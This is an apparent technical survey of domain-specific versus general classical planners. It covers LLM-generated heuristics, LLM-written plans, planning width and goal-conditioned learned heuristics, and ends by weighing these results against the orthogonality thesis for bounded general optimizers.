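In Spanner, the agent walks along a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once. In the relaxed task a used spanner stays usable, so one seems enough for all the nuts. FF's estimate can therefore remain finite after the agent has walked past spanners it needed. R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a large penalty when there are too few. Rolling Stone corrects the same kind of error in Sokoban by matching boxes to goal squares.

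For every misplaced block that the goal mentions, R1's Blocksworld heuristic adds 1 for the block itself and 2 for each block on top of it. In the earlier example, the robot arm must put block C down before it can move block B, but *h*+ favours the useless move of stacking C on B. R1's formula gives 2 after C is put down and at least 3 after it is stacked on B.

Search with R1's heuristics expanded fewer states than search with FF's in Blocksworld, Spanner, Transport and most Childsnack tasks, but more in Floortile, Rovers and Sokoban. R1's heuristic still solved more Rovers tasks than FF's within Pyperplan because it took less time to compute.

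Spanner and Blocksworld both have simple procedures that produce a plan without search. In Sokoban, which has no known procedure of this kind, the generated heuristic did not help. In *Position*, an updated version of their paper on rigour, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing conclusions about planning as a whole from domains with simple strategies. Even in Blocksworld, R1's generated heuristics failed on 24 tasks that a simple linear-time procedure could solve almost instantly.

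The gain also looks smaller against complete general planners than against single heuristics. In the learning track, LAMA scored about 366 points on the same eight domains. Each task is worth at most one point, so LAMA solved at least 366 of the 720 tasks, about as many as R1's heuristics did. By the same calculation, Stone Soup solved at least 424. R1's heuristics were handicapped by running in Python with a plain greedy search, and nobody has shown how many tasks they would solve inside a planner like LAMA.

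Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, extended the approach to numeric planning. Their results suggest that we still need domain-independence, which they had questioned in the title of an earlier version. They used 360 tasks from the 2023 numeric competition, with ten minutes for each. The best set-up with GPT-4.1's heuristics, a portfolio of ten, solved 247 tasks, while the best single general heuristic solved 217. A portfolio of six general methods solved 295, but Tuisov and colleagues chose those methods by their performance on the same tasks, which favours that portfolio.

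Relative performance again varied widely by domain. In one version of the sailing domain, GPT-4.1's heuristics solved all 20 tasks and the best general heuristic solved one. In a domain with numerical counters, GPT-4.1's heuristics solved four and the general heuristic solved 15. Newer reasoning models did not do better overall, with 220 tasks solved for GPT-5.1 and 225 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A portfolio of general and generated heuristics would have solved 304, though this figure too was calculated with hindsight. Tuisov and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's heuristics and the best general one gave similar levels of guidance on tasks that both solved.

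For optimal planning, a heuristic must never overestimate, and plausible code from a language model doesn't guarantee this. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write a program for each domain that only chooses which parts of a task to include in pattern databases. Heuristics based on these databases never overestimate, whatever the program chooses. In several domains, they matched the coverage of the best general heuristics and took much less time per state. Matching general heuristics is a modest gain for a heuristic built for one domain, but the plans are guaranteed to be optimal.

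Language models can also improve the general heuristics. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, had models repeatedly rewrite a general heuristic in C++ and kept the versions that solved more of 100 training tasks or solved them faster. They tested the results on eight domains not used in this process. With the same greedy search, the best new heuristic solved more tasks than the strongest hand-made one.

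Part of R1's advantage over FF may therefore come from FF's age, since a better general heuristic was possible. To estimate how much performance is lost by using a general heuristic, researchers should compare the best specialized heuristic with the best general one, and both are still improving.

### Language models that write whole plans

A language model can also produce the plan itself, without a search program. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, November 2025) compared several models with LAMA on 360 newly generated tasks from the same eight domains. Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt per task, with no tools. A validation program checked every plan. LAMA had 30 minutes and stopped at its first plan.

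They also ran an *obfuscated* version of every task, with all names replaced by random strings, as in a mystery domain. LAMA's results did not change.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
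| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 | 155 | 146 |

GPT-5 and LAMA performed equally well overall but were strong in different domains. GPT-5 solved every Spanner task, three times as many as LAMA. It also solved more than twice as many tasks as LAMA in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches. LAMA led in five of the other six domains. The language models could also keep long plans consistent, and several of their valid plans had more than 500 steps.

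GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when the names in them were obfuscated. DeepSeek R1's total fell further, from 157 solved tasks to 93. Meaningful names evidently helped these models, either because words like "truck" suggest how a domain works or because the models had seen the domain before.

The test separates stored knowledge from reasoning only roughly. Corrêa and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a domain despite the random names, so they could still use some stored knowledge. Random strings may also make a text harder for a model to process, which would lower its score even if it reasoned only from the structure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks in four domains when the names were meaningless. It produced considerably more reasoning text on the obfuscated tasks, which may have compensated for the missing names. But it attempted each task only once, so some of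 these differences could be due to chance.

In a 2026 revision of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the standard tasks, while Scorpion Maidu, the general planner that won the 2023 satisficing track, solved 234. On the obfuscated tasks, where names give almost no help, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231, three fewer than Scorpion Maidu's 234. It kept 94% of its coverage, compared with 74% for GPT-5.

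A language model such as DeepSeek R1 is hard to classify as either a general planner or a domain-specific solver, because it accepts any PDDL task but its training data almost certainly include a great deal about stacking blocks and delivering parcels. It also uses far more computation. LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. Equal coverage under such different conditions is weak evidence of equal efficiency.

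### What the knowledge costs and where it applies

The reported costs of producing the knowledge, or of producing a plan directly, vary widely:

| Method | Covers | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning LPG | one domain | ten runs of 48 processor hours |
| Tuning Fast Downward | one domain | up to five processor days |
| 2023 learning track | one domain | up to 24 hours |
| DeepSeek R1's heuristics | one domain | $0.77, and five to seven hours to generate them |
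| Gestrin and Seipp's heuristics | any domain | $16 to $33 per run in model fees |
| GPT-5 writing plans | one task | about $0.14 |

Tuning LPG for Blocksworld took 480 processor hours and saved about 101 seconds on an average medium task, so it would save computing time overall only after some 17,000 such tasks. The 77 cents for Corrêa and colleagues' heuristics covers only the language model's answers. Testing 25 candidates on 99 tasks for up to five minutes each could add as much as 206 processor hours. Tuisov and colleagues had to translate every domain into the programming language Rust by hand. None of these figures includes the cost of training the language model, which is shared among all its users.

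Katz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the full budget, including failed attempts and repairs. They also cite evidence that models score substantially higher on tasks that overlap with their training data. Corrêa and colleagues reduced this overlap by generating new tasks, but the domains were old, and heuristics and strategies for some of them were published decades ago. Nobody has measured how much R1's heuristics derive from that literature. The example heuristic for Logistics in the prompt may also have helped in Transport, another delivery domain.

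Knowledge of this kind also applies only to tasks like the ones used to select it. Spanner's PDDL rules allow any map, but every task in the set has a one-way corridor, so the tests don't measure how a heuristic selected on them would perform on other maps. The tasks also share the same kind of goal, and R1's Spanner heuristic works through the loose nuts one by one. If the goal were instead for the agent to carry three spanners to the gate and leave the nuts alone, that heuristic would give little guidance, while FF would compute its estimate from the new goal.

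## Experiments that change the goal and keep the rules fixed

Giving a Spanner task a different goal is simple, but researchers have rarely run experiments like this. Most planning results compare domains, where the rules, the starting situation and the goal all change together. The largest experiment that changed only the goal came from research on *width*, a measure of how many facts a search must track together to reach a goal.

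### A search that keeps only what is new

*Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2012) introduced a search called IW(*k*), short for iterated width. It is a breadth-first search, so it examines the states one action from the start, then those two actions away, and so on. But it discards a new state unless it contains a combination of at most *k* facts that no earlier state contained. IW(1) requires a new fact, and IW(2) also accepts a new pair of facts.

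If the goal of the delivery example is only "parcel at C", IW(1) runs like this:

| Current state | Action | New fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck at A, parcel at B | drive to B | truck at B | keep |
| truck at B, parcel at B | drive to A | none | discard |
| truck at B, parcel at B | drive to C | truck at C | keep |
| truck at B, parcel at B | load | parcel in truck | keep |
| truck at C, parcel at B | drive to B | none | discard |
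| truck at B, parcel in truck | drive to C | none | discard |
| truck at B, parcel in truck | drive to A | none | discard |
| truck at B, parcel in truck | unload | none | discard |

No states remain, so IW(1) fails. It discarded the state it needed, with the truck at C and the parcel on board, because each of those facts had already appeared in earlier states. IW(2) keeps this state because the pair is new, and unloading then completes the shortest plan. The full algorithm, IW, runs IW(0), IW(1), IW(2) and so on until one succeeds.

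IW(2) saves nothing here, since every state consists of just one pair of facts. The savings appear in larger tasks. With ten places and eighty parcels there are about 2 × 10^84 states but only 890 facts. IW(*k*) expands at most *N*^*k* states, where *N* is the number of facts, so the limit is 890 states for *k* = 1, about 790,000 for *k* = 2 and 705 million for *k* = 3. Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, give a bound on the running time that is proportional to

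*b* · *N*^(2*k* − 1),

where *b* is the largest number of actions applicable in any state. This is polynomial for a fixed *k*, but the power rises quickly.

The width of a task is the smallest *k* for which there is a chain of fact combinations *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ, each with at most *k* facts, such that:

- *t*₀ is true at the start
- every shortest plan for one combination becomes a shortest plan for the next by adding a single action
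- every shortest plan for *t*ₘ is a shortest plan for the goal.

IW(*k*) finds a shortest plan whenever the width is at most *k*. Width depends on a chain of facts, or sets of facts, leading to the goal, in which every shortest plan for one link must extend by one action to a shortest plan for the next. *Computing Planning Width*, by Song, Umboh and colleagues, gives a Blocksworld example. Block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have C on A. A robot arm can put A and then B on the table, pick up C and stack it on A. But "the arm holds C" can't be a link on its own, because an equally short plan reaches it by putting B on A, which blocks the last move. The link has to include both the fact that the arm holds C and the fact that nothing is on A.

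IW uses the goal only as its stopping condition. If IW(2) kept searching after reaching its goal, one run would find a shortest plan for every single-fact goal of width 2 or less.

### Competition goals reduced to single facts

Lipovetzky and Geffner took tasks from 37 competition domains and split each into tasks with a single goal fact, so a task with eight goal facts became eight tasks. This gave 37,921 tasks in all. For each one, they recorded the *effective width*, the smallest *k* for which IW(*k*) found a plan. The effective width can be lower than the true width but never higher.

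Averaged over the domains, 37.0% of the tasks had effective width 1, 51.3% had effective width 2, and 11.7% were above 2. In 26 of the domains, no task was above 2. Tasks above 2 were concentrated in a few domains, including Openstacks (100% of tasks), the cocktail-mixing domain Barman (91%) and the household-robot domain Tidybot (49%). Effective width also varied within domains. In Sokoban, 37% of the single-fact goals had effective width 1, 36% had 2 and 27% had more, though some of this variation comes from differences between the mazes.

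With two hours and 2 GB of memory per task, IW solved 34,627 tasks (91%), while ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762. A greedy search with HSP's additive heuristic solved 34,849, so IW almost matched it without using the goal for guidance. These totals depend heavily on VisitAll, a domain in which a robot visits the cells of a grid, because it accounts for 58% of the tasks, all with effective width 1. Without VisitAll, IW's success rate falls to about 79%. The averages over domains are not dominated by VisitAll in this way.

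Lipovetzky and Geffner conclude that when a domain has low width for single-fact goals, any difficulty in its tasks must come from combining goals. They proved that this width is at most 2 for Blocksworld, Logistics and sliding-tile puzzles. For most of the other domains, the evidence is experimental.

Bonet and Geffner later offered an explanation for the low widths. In many domains, a simple strategy reaches any single-fact goal by a shortest route, and tracking a few facts at a time is enough to measure progress along that route. To clear a block, for example, the arm picks up the blocks above it one by one and puts them on the table. Each step makes one new fact true, such as "the arm holds D" or "D is on the table", so the width is 1. Putting block x on block y has width 2, because at some point both have to be clear at once.

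Width also depends on how the problem is described. Reaching a particular cell on a grid has width 1 if one fact gives the robot's cell, and width 2 if one fact gives its row and another gives its column.

### Why combined goals are harder

Bonet and Geffner analyse a delivery domain in which an agent carries packages to a target cell, one at a time. With one package the width is 2. With two, IW(2) discards states that lead to the goal. Suppose the first package is delivered, the agent holds the second, and the agent is in a certain cell on the way to the target. Each pair of these three facts has appeared in an earlier state. The agent was in that cell with empty hands after the first delivery, and it carried the second package through the cell in a state where the first was undelivered. IW(2) therefore discards the new state. Bonet and Geffner prove that no fixed *k* is enough for all numbers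 of packages, because *k* facts cannot record that *k* + 1 packages have arrived.

Blocksworld with arbitrary goals also has unbounded width, unless P = NP. If its width were bounded, IW could find shortest plans in polynomial time, but finding them is NP-hard.

Planners can avoid this growth by achieving the goal facts one at a time. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *serialized* version, SIW, runs IW until some state satisfies one more goal fact than before, then starts a new search from that state. SIW achieves the goal facts in whatever order IW reaches them.

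SIW also checks whether it would have to undo a goal it has achieved. In the original delivery example, the goal "truck at A" is true from the start. SIW temporarily bans every action that deletes this fact, so the truck cannot leave A. The relaxed task then has no solution, and SIW does not count the goal as achieved yet. It delivers the parcel first and sends the truck home afterwards.

On the 1,150 original tasks, SIW solved 819 and the greedy search with HSP's heuristic solved 789. The following domains show how much can change when the rules stay the same and the goal grows from one fact to many:

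| Domain | Single-fact goals with effective width 1 or 2 | Original tasks | Solved by SIW | Solved with HSP's heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisitAll | 100% | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Parking | 100% | 20 | 17 | 2 |
| ParcPrinter | 100% | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Pegsol | 100% | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Trucks | 100% | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| NoMystery | 100% | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Floortile | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 73% | 30 | 3 | 23 |

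In Floortile, robots paint a pattern on a floor. Each tile is easy to paint on its own, but neither method could complete any pattern. HSP's heuristic did solve every task in Pegsol and ParcPrinter, so the combined goals there were manageable. SIW's failures in those two domains came from how it divided the goals.

Novelty is also useful inside an ordinary planner. Lipovetzky and Geffner combined it with landmarks, helpful actions and HSP's heuristic in a planner that solved 1,070 of the 1,150 tasks, compared with 1,065 for the 2011 version of LAMA. A slightly simpler version solved 1,020 tasks, but only 965 without the heuristic and 902 without novelty.

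### When one goal at a time fails

*Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains* (Drexler, Seipp and Geffner, 2021) examines domains where SIW fails although a suitable program could find plans in polynomial time. In Driverlog, a truck that has reached its destination may have to leave again to carry a package. In Grid, a key may already be at its target when the robot needs it to open a lock. A planner can recover from these situations if it allows achieved goals to be undone.

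In other domains, the planner cannot undo the mistake. In Childsnack, the planner may give gluten-free sandwiches to children who could eat any kind, leaving too few for the children with an allergy. In Schedule, rolling an object gives it the right shape but makes it hot, which can prevent later work on it.

Drexler and colleagues corrected the order by writing a *sketch* for each domain, a short set of rules that specify which changes count as progress. Under the Driverlog rules, the planner delivers the packages first, then moves the trucks to their destinations and finally the drivers. Each remaining subproblem has width 1, so the planner provably solves every Driverlog task in polynomial time. In their experiments, they stopped at *k* = 2 because larger values made the planner too slow.

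Sketches are domain knowledge, and they can depend on the form of the goal. The Floortile sketch allows a robot to paint a tile only if the robots can still paint all the remaining ones. The proof that this sketch has low width assumes that the area to be painted is always a rectangle, so a different shape might need a different sketch. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns sketches instead of relying on a person to write them.

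In general, a planner cannot quickly determine in advance which goals will be easy. Song and colleagues proved that deciding whether a task's width is at most a given number is PSPACE-complete, as hard as planning. Even for a fixed limit such as 2, the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. The planner can still try IW(1) and IW(2), but if both fail, that shows only that the width is above 2.

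### Learned heuristics that take the goal as input

A neural network can learn a heuristic for one domain and still accept different goals. DeepCubeA, the learned Rubik's Cube solver, had one fixed goal, and a new goal would have required more than a day of training. In *Specifying Goals to Deep Neural Networks with Answer Set Programming*, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal changed the network so that it takes a state *s* and a set of goal states *G* as input. They describe *G* with a list of facts, such as "there is a red sticker at position 12", and any state that contains all of them is a goal state.

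To create a training example, the program starts from a random state, makes a random number of random moves, and lists the facts that are true at the end. It then deletes some of them at random and uses the rest as the goal. The network learns to match the target

*h*′(*s*, *G*) = the minimum, over all actions *a*, of *c*(*s*, *a*) + *h*(*s*′, *G*),

where *c*(*s*, *a*) is the cost of the action and *s*′ is the state it leads to. States in *G* have the value 0. Repeated updates of this kind gradually carry information about distance outwards from the goal.

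Agostinelli and colleagues compared the new solver, DeepCubeAg, with Fast Downward. The general planner used A\* search with each of three heuristics, including FF's. Both had 200 seconds per task. The table gives the best of Fast Downward's three results:

| Puzzle | Goal | DeepCubeAg | Fast Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | solved cube | 100% | 0% |
| Rubik's Cube | random | 99.4% | 33.8% |
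| 15-puzzle | standard order | 100% | 80.8% |
| 15-puzzle | random | 100% | 89.2% |
| 24-puzzle | standard order | 100% | 1.0% |
| 24-puzzle | random | 99.6% | 26.0% |
| Sokoban | boxes on goal squares | 100% | 100% |

Fast Downward did much better with random goals, mainly because many of them took few moves to reach. A random goal could specify every sticker on the cube, a few stickers or none. The random cube goals that Fast Downward solved took about seven moves on average, whereas DeepCubeAg's solutions averaged 15.

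The comparison favours DeepCubeAg because it ran on two graphics processors after long training, and because the general planner used A\*, which is not the quickest way to find a plan of any quality. Even so, the planner with FF's heuristic was faster in Sokoban, taking 0.32 seconds per task compared with DeepCubeAg's 0.95.

For the cost of not knowing the goal in advance, the more informative comparison is with the original DeepCubeA, which learned only the standard goal. The two networks have nearly the same design, and both solvers solved every task in this comparison:

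| Puzzle, standard goal | Average plan length, one goal | Average plan length, any goal | Shortest plans, one goal | Shortest plans, any goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 21.50 | 22.03 | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| 15-puzzle | 52.03 | 52.02 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 24-puzzle | 89.49 | 90.47 | 97.0% | 55.2% |

Accepting any goal lengthened the plans by 2.5% on the cube and 1.1% on the 24-puzzle, but did not lengthen them on the 15-puzzle. DeepCubeAg found far fewer shortest plans on the two harder puzzles, but its other plans were only slightly longer than the shortest. Its searches took longer on the cube (42 seconds instead of 24) and less time on the other two puzzles. The solvers examined very different numbers of states, so search time is a poor measure of the heuristics. Plan length is better evidence, and comparing it comes close to the test that the Blocksworld results could not provide.

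Agostinelli and colleagues also described goals by their properties, using a logic program. A separate solver finds lists of facts that satisfy the program, and DeepCubeAg tries to reach a state matching each list in turn until it succeeds. It reached all four new cube patterns they tested from every starting state, without further training. Search time depended heavily on the pattern, averaging about two seconds for crosses on all six faces and 374 seconds for a cup shape on each of four faces. For the cups, DeepCubeAg had to try about 42 lists, many of which may have described impossible cubes.

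How a person words such a goal can also affect the search. In *A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure*, Agostinelli (2025) found that letting the description state what must not be true could make goals much more efficient to reach.

### How many of the possible goals researchers have tested

Single-fact goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. The delivery domain with ten places and eighty parcels has 890 of them. A longer goal can specify any of 11 positions for each parcel (the ten places or the truck) and any of ten for the truck, or leave any of these positions open, which gives about 2 × 10^87 possible goals. Most of these are still easy to achieve by moving one parcel at a time. The number of untested goals is therefore a weaker reason for caution than the failures in domains like Floortile, where the goals interfere with each other.

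Lipovetzky and Geffner also took their facts from the goals that competition organisers had selected, which are presumably more natural and easier to reach than many other facts. Even a single fact can be hard to achieve. In TPP, a shopping domain, "five units of this product are in storage" is one fact, but the trucks may have to buy from several markets to make it true, which increases the width. If one added a final action that required eighty deliveries and produced the fact "finished", achieving that single fact would be as hard as the whole job.

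The learned heuristics have a similar bias, because their training goals come from random moves. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (Agostinelli, 2026) warns that generating goals this way fails in many domains. Where dead ends are common, most random walks end in one, so the network sees little of the rest of the domain. Rubik's Cube and sliding-tile puzzles avoid the problem because every move is reversible. Some theoretical help comes from *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025), which provides the first guarantees on how heuristics that take the goal as input generalize beyond their training data.

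All of these experiments use goals that describe a final state, so they don't cover objectives such as collecting as much data as possible, an objective that FF ignored in the 2002 Satellite problems. Random planning tasks have less natural goals, but their rules are also random, so they can't isolate the effect of the goal. No planning competition has kept a domain and its starting states fixed while sampling goals systematically.

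## What the results imply about general optimizers with limited computation

A planner that reads its goal from a file resembles, on a small scale, the agent in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which could be highly intelligent and have almost any final goal. The comparison is most interesting for a *bounded optimizer*, an agent that searches for good actions with limited time and memory. With unlimited computing power, an agent could simply check every plan, whatever its goal. Getting from planners to bounded agents in general takes an argument like this:

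1. One program can accept any goal in its input language and search for a plan that achieves it.
2. The program can work out its own guidance for the search, whatever the goal.
3. With this guidance, it achieves most goals almost as cheaply as a program written for that goal could.
4. The same is true of agents that have to learn how their world works and can have goals of any kind.
5. So a capable agent with limited computation could pursue almost any goal efficiently.

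The main writers on the thesis do not argue this way from planning research. Bostrom's discussion of it mentions no planning programs, and Armstrong's references include no planning research. Two critiques, Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* and Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis*, cite no planner results. John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) comes closest. It uses A\* search and relaxed problems as examples but does not mention planners or their competitions. Testing these writers' claims against planner results therefore goes beyond what they wrote.

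Premise 1 is true almost by definition, within the limits of the input language. Those limits can matter a lot. For example, in the 2002 Satellite problems, FF achieved every stated goal but collected none of the data that the organisers wanted.

### One agent for every goal, or a different agent for each

Millidge distinguishes *orthogonality in design* from *orthogonality at runtime*. The first means that for any goal, someone could construct an agent that pursues it. The second means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Bostrom's thesis is about design, since it concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a possible combination need not be easy to create in practice.

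A general planner is an example of orthogonality at runtime. Its poor performance in Blocksworld is evidence that switching freely between goals and domains can take a lot of computation. A linear-time Blocksworld program pursues the same goals efficiently, so the planner's performance is not evidence against orthogonality in design. The specialized solvers that outperform general planners therefore support Bostrom's thesis. They also fit the strong form described by Arbital, which allows for any difficulty that belongs to the goal itself. Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is hard for every program, so slowness there does not count against the strong form.

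Armstrong gives the most direct argument about bounded agents, since the paper uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. In one thought experiment, a being with unlimited resources and some goal G designs the most effective agent for G that could exist in our world. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to believe that, for some G, this designer would fail, as would a human society with a million years to work on the problem.

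This is a good reason to expect that a capable agent is possible for most goals. But the best possible agent for G could still be bad at achieving G. Armstrong excludes some of these cases, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Planning research has less exotic cases, such as some specially constructed Airport tasks in which the goal is short but the shortest plan is exponentially long.

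Armstrong's second argument uses an *oracle*, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If someone connected the oracle to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI could ask what each decision would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. The pair would act as a superintelligent agent with goal G.

Classical planners show a limit of this argument. They already have a simple kind of perfect oracle, a PDDL description that specifies exactly what every action does, and they still fail on many tasks. With 100 applicable actions at each step, there are 10^20 possible ten-step plans, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. The oracle makes the pair efficient only if it can also answer "Which plan is best for G?", and then the oracle has to do the searching. Predicting consequences well is therefore not enough to make the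 pair efficient, though this does not refute Armstrong, who allows the oracle to be superintelligent.

Arbital's argument starts with agents that have unlimited computing power. Researchers can write down a formula for such an agent whatever its goal is. Someone who thinks only benevolent agents can be efficient would have to claim that nobody can turn the formula into a practical algorithm unless the goal is benevolent. According to Arbital, there is no reason to believe this.

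Planning research has a partial parallel. Replacing exhaustive search with relaxed plans worked very well in Logistics and poorly in Blocksworld with a robot arm, so it is normal for a shortcut to work for some tasks and not others. But whether it works depends on features of the task such as dead ends and conflicts between subgoals, and no planner result suggests that worthwhile goals are easier to pursue efficiently than pointless ones.

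### Heuristics that survive a change of goal

Wentworth observes that people can do many jobs they have never done before without first learning a new set of heuristics for each. Wentworth's two explanations are that there are general methods for generating heuristics and that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

The best-understood general method is to relax the problem, as planners do when they ignore delete lists. In a maze, one can ignore the walls and move in the direction that reduces the straight-line distance to the exit. Someone with a full calendar can plan a shopping trip by first finding a free hour and choosing the shop later. This also works for meetings, workouts and holidays, because the person is short of time whatever the purpose. Wentworth calls such heuristics "environment-dependent but relatively goal-agnostic".

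HSP and FF are stronger evidence for the first explanation than Wentworth's own examples, because they generate a heuristic automatically for any task in their input language. In that sense premise 2 is true, but how well the heuristic guides the search depends on which constraints the planner ignores. The busy shopper keeps the time constraint because the shopper is short of time. FF ignores delete effects in every domain, which does little harm in most delivery problems but a great deal in Sokoban. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Leon Lang argues that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction, because one already needs some understanding of the problem to know what to relax.

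The claim about goals also fits the method better than it fits the method's accuracy. In the delivery example, FF could be given any of the goals equally easily, but its guidance was better for some than for others. The word "relatively" in Wentworth's claim allows for this difference, and Wentworth acknowledges in the post that general-purpose search cannot solve every problem.

### The price of not knowing the goal

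Millidge argues that search with interchangeable goals takes so much computation that practical systems mostly avoid it. A planner has to work out its actions from scratch each time. A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, can instead store the results of its experience in a *policy*, which maps situations directly to actions and takes very little computation to use. However, a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another, and the system may never have learned facts that were irrelevant to the reward it trained on.

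Millidge regards this as a case of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which implies that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is of little use for estimating how much efficiency a general system loses in practice, because that average includes vast numbers of problems with no structure. Millidge thinks the important question is how steeply efficiency falls as a system becomes more general.

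In experiments with planners, LPG took about seven times as long with shared settings as with settings tuned for each domain, and System R took about 200,000 times as long as a dedicated Blocksworld method. Both slowdowns come mainly from not knowing the domain in advance. The closest test of not knowing the goal in advance compared two learned solvers for the Rubik's Cube, and the one that accepted any goal found plans only 2.5% longer than the other's.

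The cube result also shows that stored experience can serve more than one goal. One reader of Millidge's post similarly observed that large AI models trained on human text can pursue most goals that people plausibly have, though not every conceivable one.

Reinforcement learning theory measures more exactly how much effort one part of the process, gathering information, requires. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that after a single exploration phase of limited length, without any reward, an agent can compute nearly optimal behaviour for any number of reward functions.

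*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) makes it possible to compare two kinds of preparation. Here |*S*| is the number of states, |*A*| the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in each attempt, and ε the distance from the best possible result that the agent may accept. For small ε, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the agent needs these numbers of samples:

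- about |*S*| · |*A*| · *H*³ / ε² if the reward will come from a limited set of possibilities
- at least |*S*|² · |*A*| · *H*³ / ε² if it could be any reward at all.

Preparing for every reward therefore multiplies the work by about |*S*|. In the delivery example, which has 12 states, the factor would be about 12. With ten places and eighty parcels, there are about 2 × 10^84 states, so even the less demanding preparation would be infeasible. These are worst-case results for agents that must learn about each state separately.

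Agents can avoid that if the environment has the right kind of simple structure. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for environments whose rules and rewards both have a simple linear form. The number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states. The paper also proves that preparing without knowing the reward can take exponentially many samples when the only simple thing is the function that gives the value of each action for that reward. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest when the useful structure appears only after the agent knows its goal. If the structure is in the rules, an agent can prepare for many goals with relatively few samples.

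### Why growth matters more than a constant factor

Faster computers can make up for a constant slowdown, like planner P's in the opening example, but they help much less with a growing one, like planner Q's. Suppose that three imaginary programs can each plan for 50 blocks in a minute. The first takes twice as long for every five added blocks, the second takes time proportional to the cube of the number of blocks, and the third takes time proportional to the number itself. With more computing power, they could plan for these numbers of blocks in a minute:

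| Computing power | Doubles every 5 blocks | Cubic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 times as much | 100 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 150 | 5,000 | 50,000,000 |

A thousandfold increase in computation lets the first program handle only 50 more blocks, because 1,000 is about ten doublings and each doubling adds five blocks. The linear program can handle a thousand times as many blocks. On today's computer, the linear program would take ten minutes to solve a problem with 500 blocks, and the first program would take about 10^27 minutes.

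Real solvers can behave like the first program. On the long Sokoban level that researchers solved from various starting points, the general planner Stone Soup took roughly three times as long for every ten steps further from the goal it started. At that rate, a computer a thousand times as fast would let it start about 58 steps further back. But the dedicated solver Sokolution eventually slowed down even more sharply, and the same computer would give it only about 29 more steps. Exponential growth in solving time can therefore come from the problem as well as from the planner's generality.

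Extra hardware would hardly help a bounded agent that plans like the first program, but finding the linear method would let it solve the larger problems without any extra hardware. Premise 3 is false for current general planners in Blocksworld, but this does not prove that a general agent must remain so far behind.

### Can a bounded agent keep its goal separate?

All these comparisons assume that one can change an agent's goal without changing the rest of the agent. Taylor doubts this is true of bounded agents. Taylor's *obliqueness thesis* is that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and goals that stay the same. On this view, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals, though it does not lead all agents to the same ones.

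Taylor argues that different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is one in three. Taking an umbrella has a value of 6 in the rain and 2 in dry weather, while leaving it at home has a value of 0 in the rain and 4 in dry weather. The expected values are about 3.3 and 2.7, so the agent takes the umbrella. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is one in two but cares half as much about what happens in the rain, so the umbrella's value in the rain is 3 instead of 6 and the other values are unchanged. Its expected values are 2.5 and 2, exactly three quarters of the first agent's. The two agents will behave identically in any such choice that depends on the weather, so nobody can tell from their choices which beliefs and values they have.

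Taylor's model of a bounded reasoner is *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. As it runs longer, its probabilities become more consistent with one another, which changes even the probabilities of statements that can never be settled. If some statements were about how valuable an outcome is, further reasoning would change their probabilities too.

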